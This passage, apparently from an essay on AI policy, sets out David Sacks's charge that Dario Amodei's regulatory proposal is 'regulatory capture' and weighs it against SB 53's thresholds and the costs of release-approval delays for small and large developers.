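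David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He objects that large companies can use regulation to keep out competitors. Anthropic could easily afford compliance lawyers and visiting evaluators, while a small developer might struggle to. Executives who already know the regulators would also have an advantage under any approval system.

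How serious this problem is depends on where the law sets its threshold. SB 53 avoids most of it by applying its heaviest duties only to companies with large revenues and very large models, and a federal law could do the same. Amodei's proposed wait would also restrict whichever companies had the strongest internal models, including his own, and give their competitors time to catch up. Sacks's objection is stronger against release approvals, because a delay of a few months could bankrupt a small company but only inconvenience a large one.
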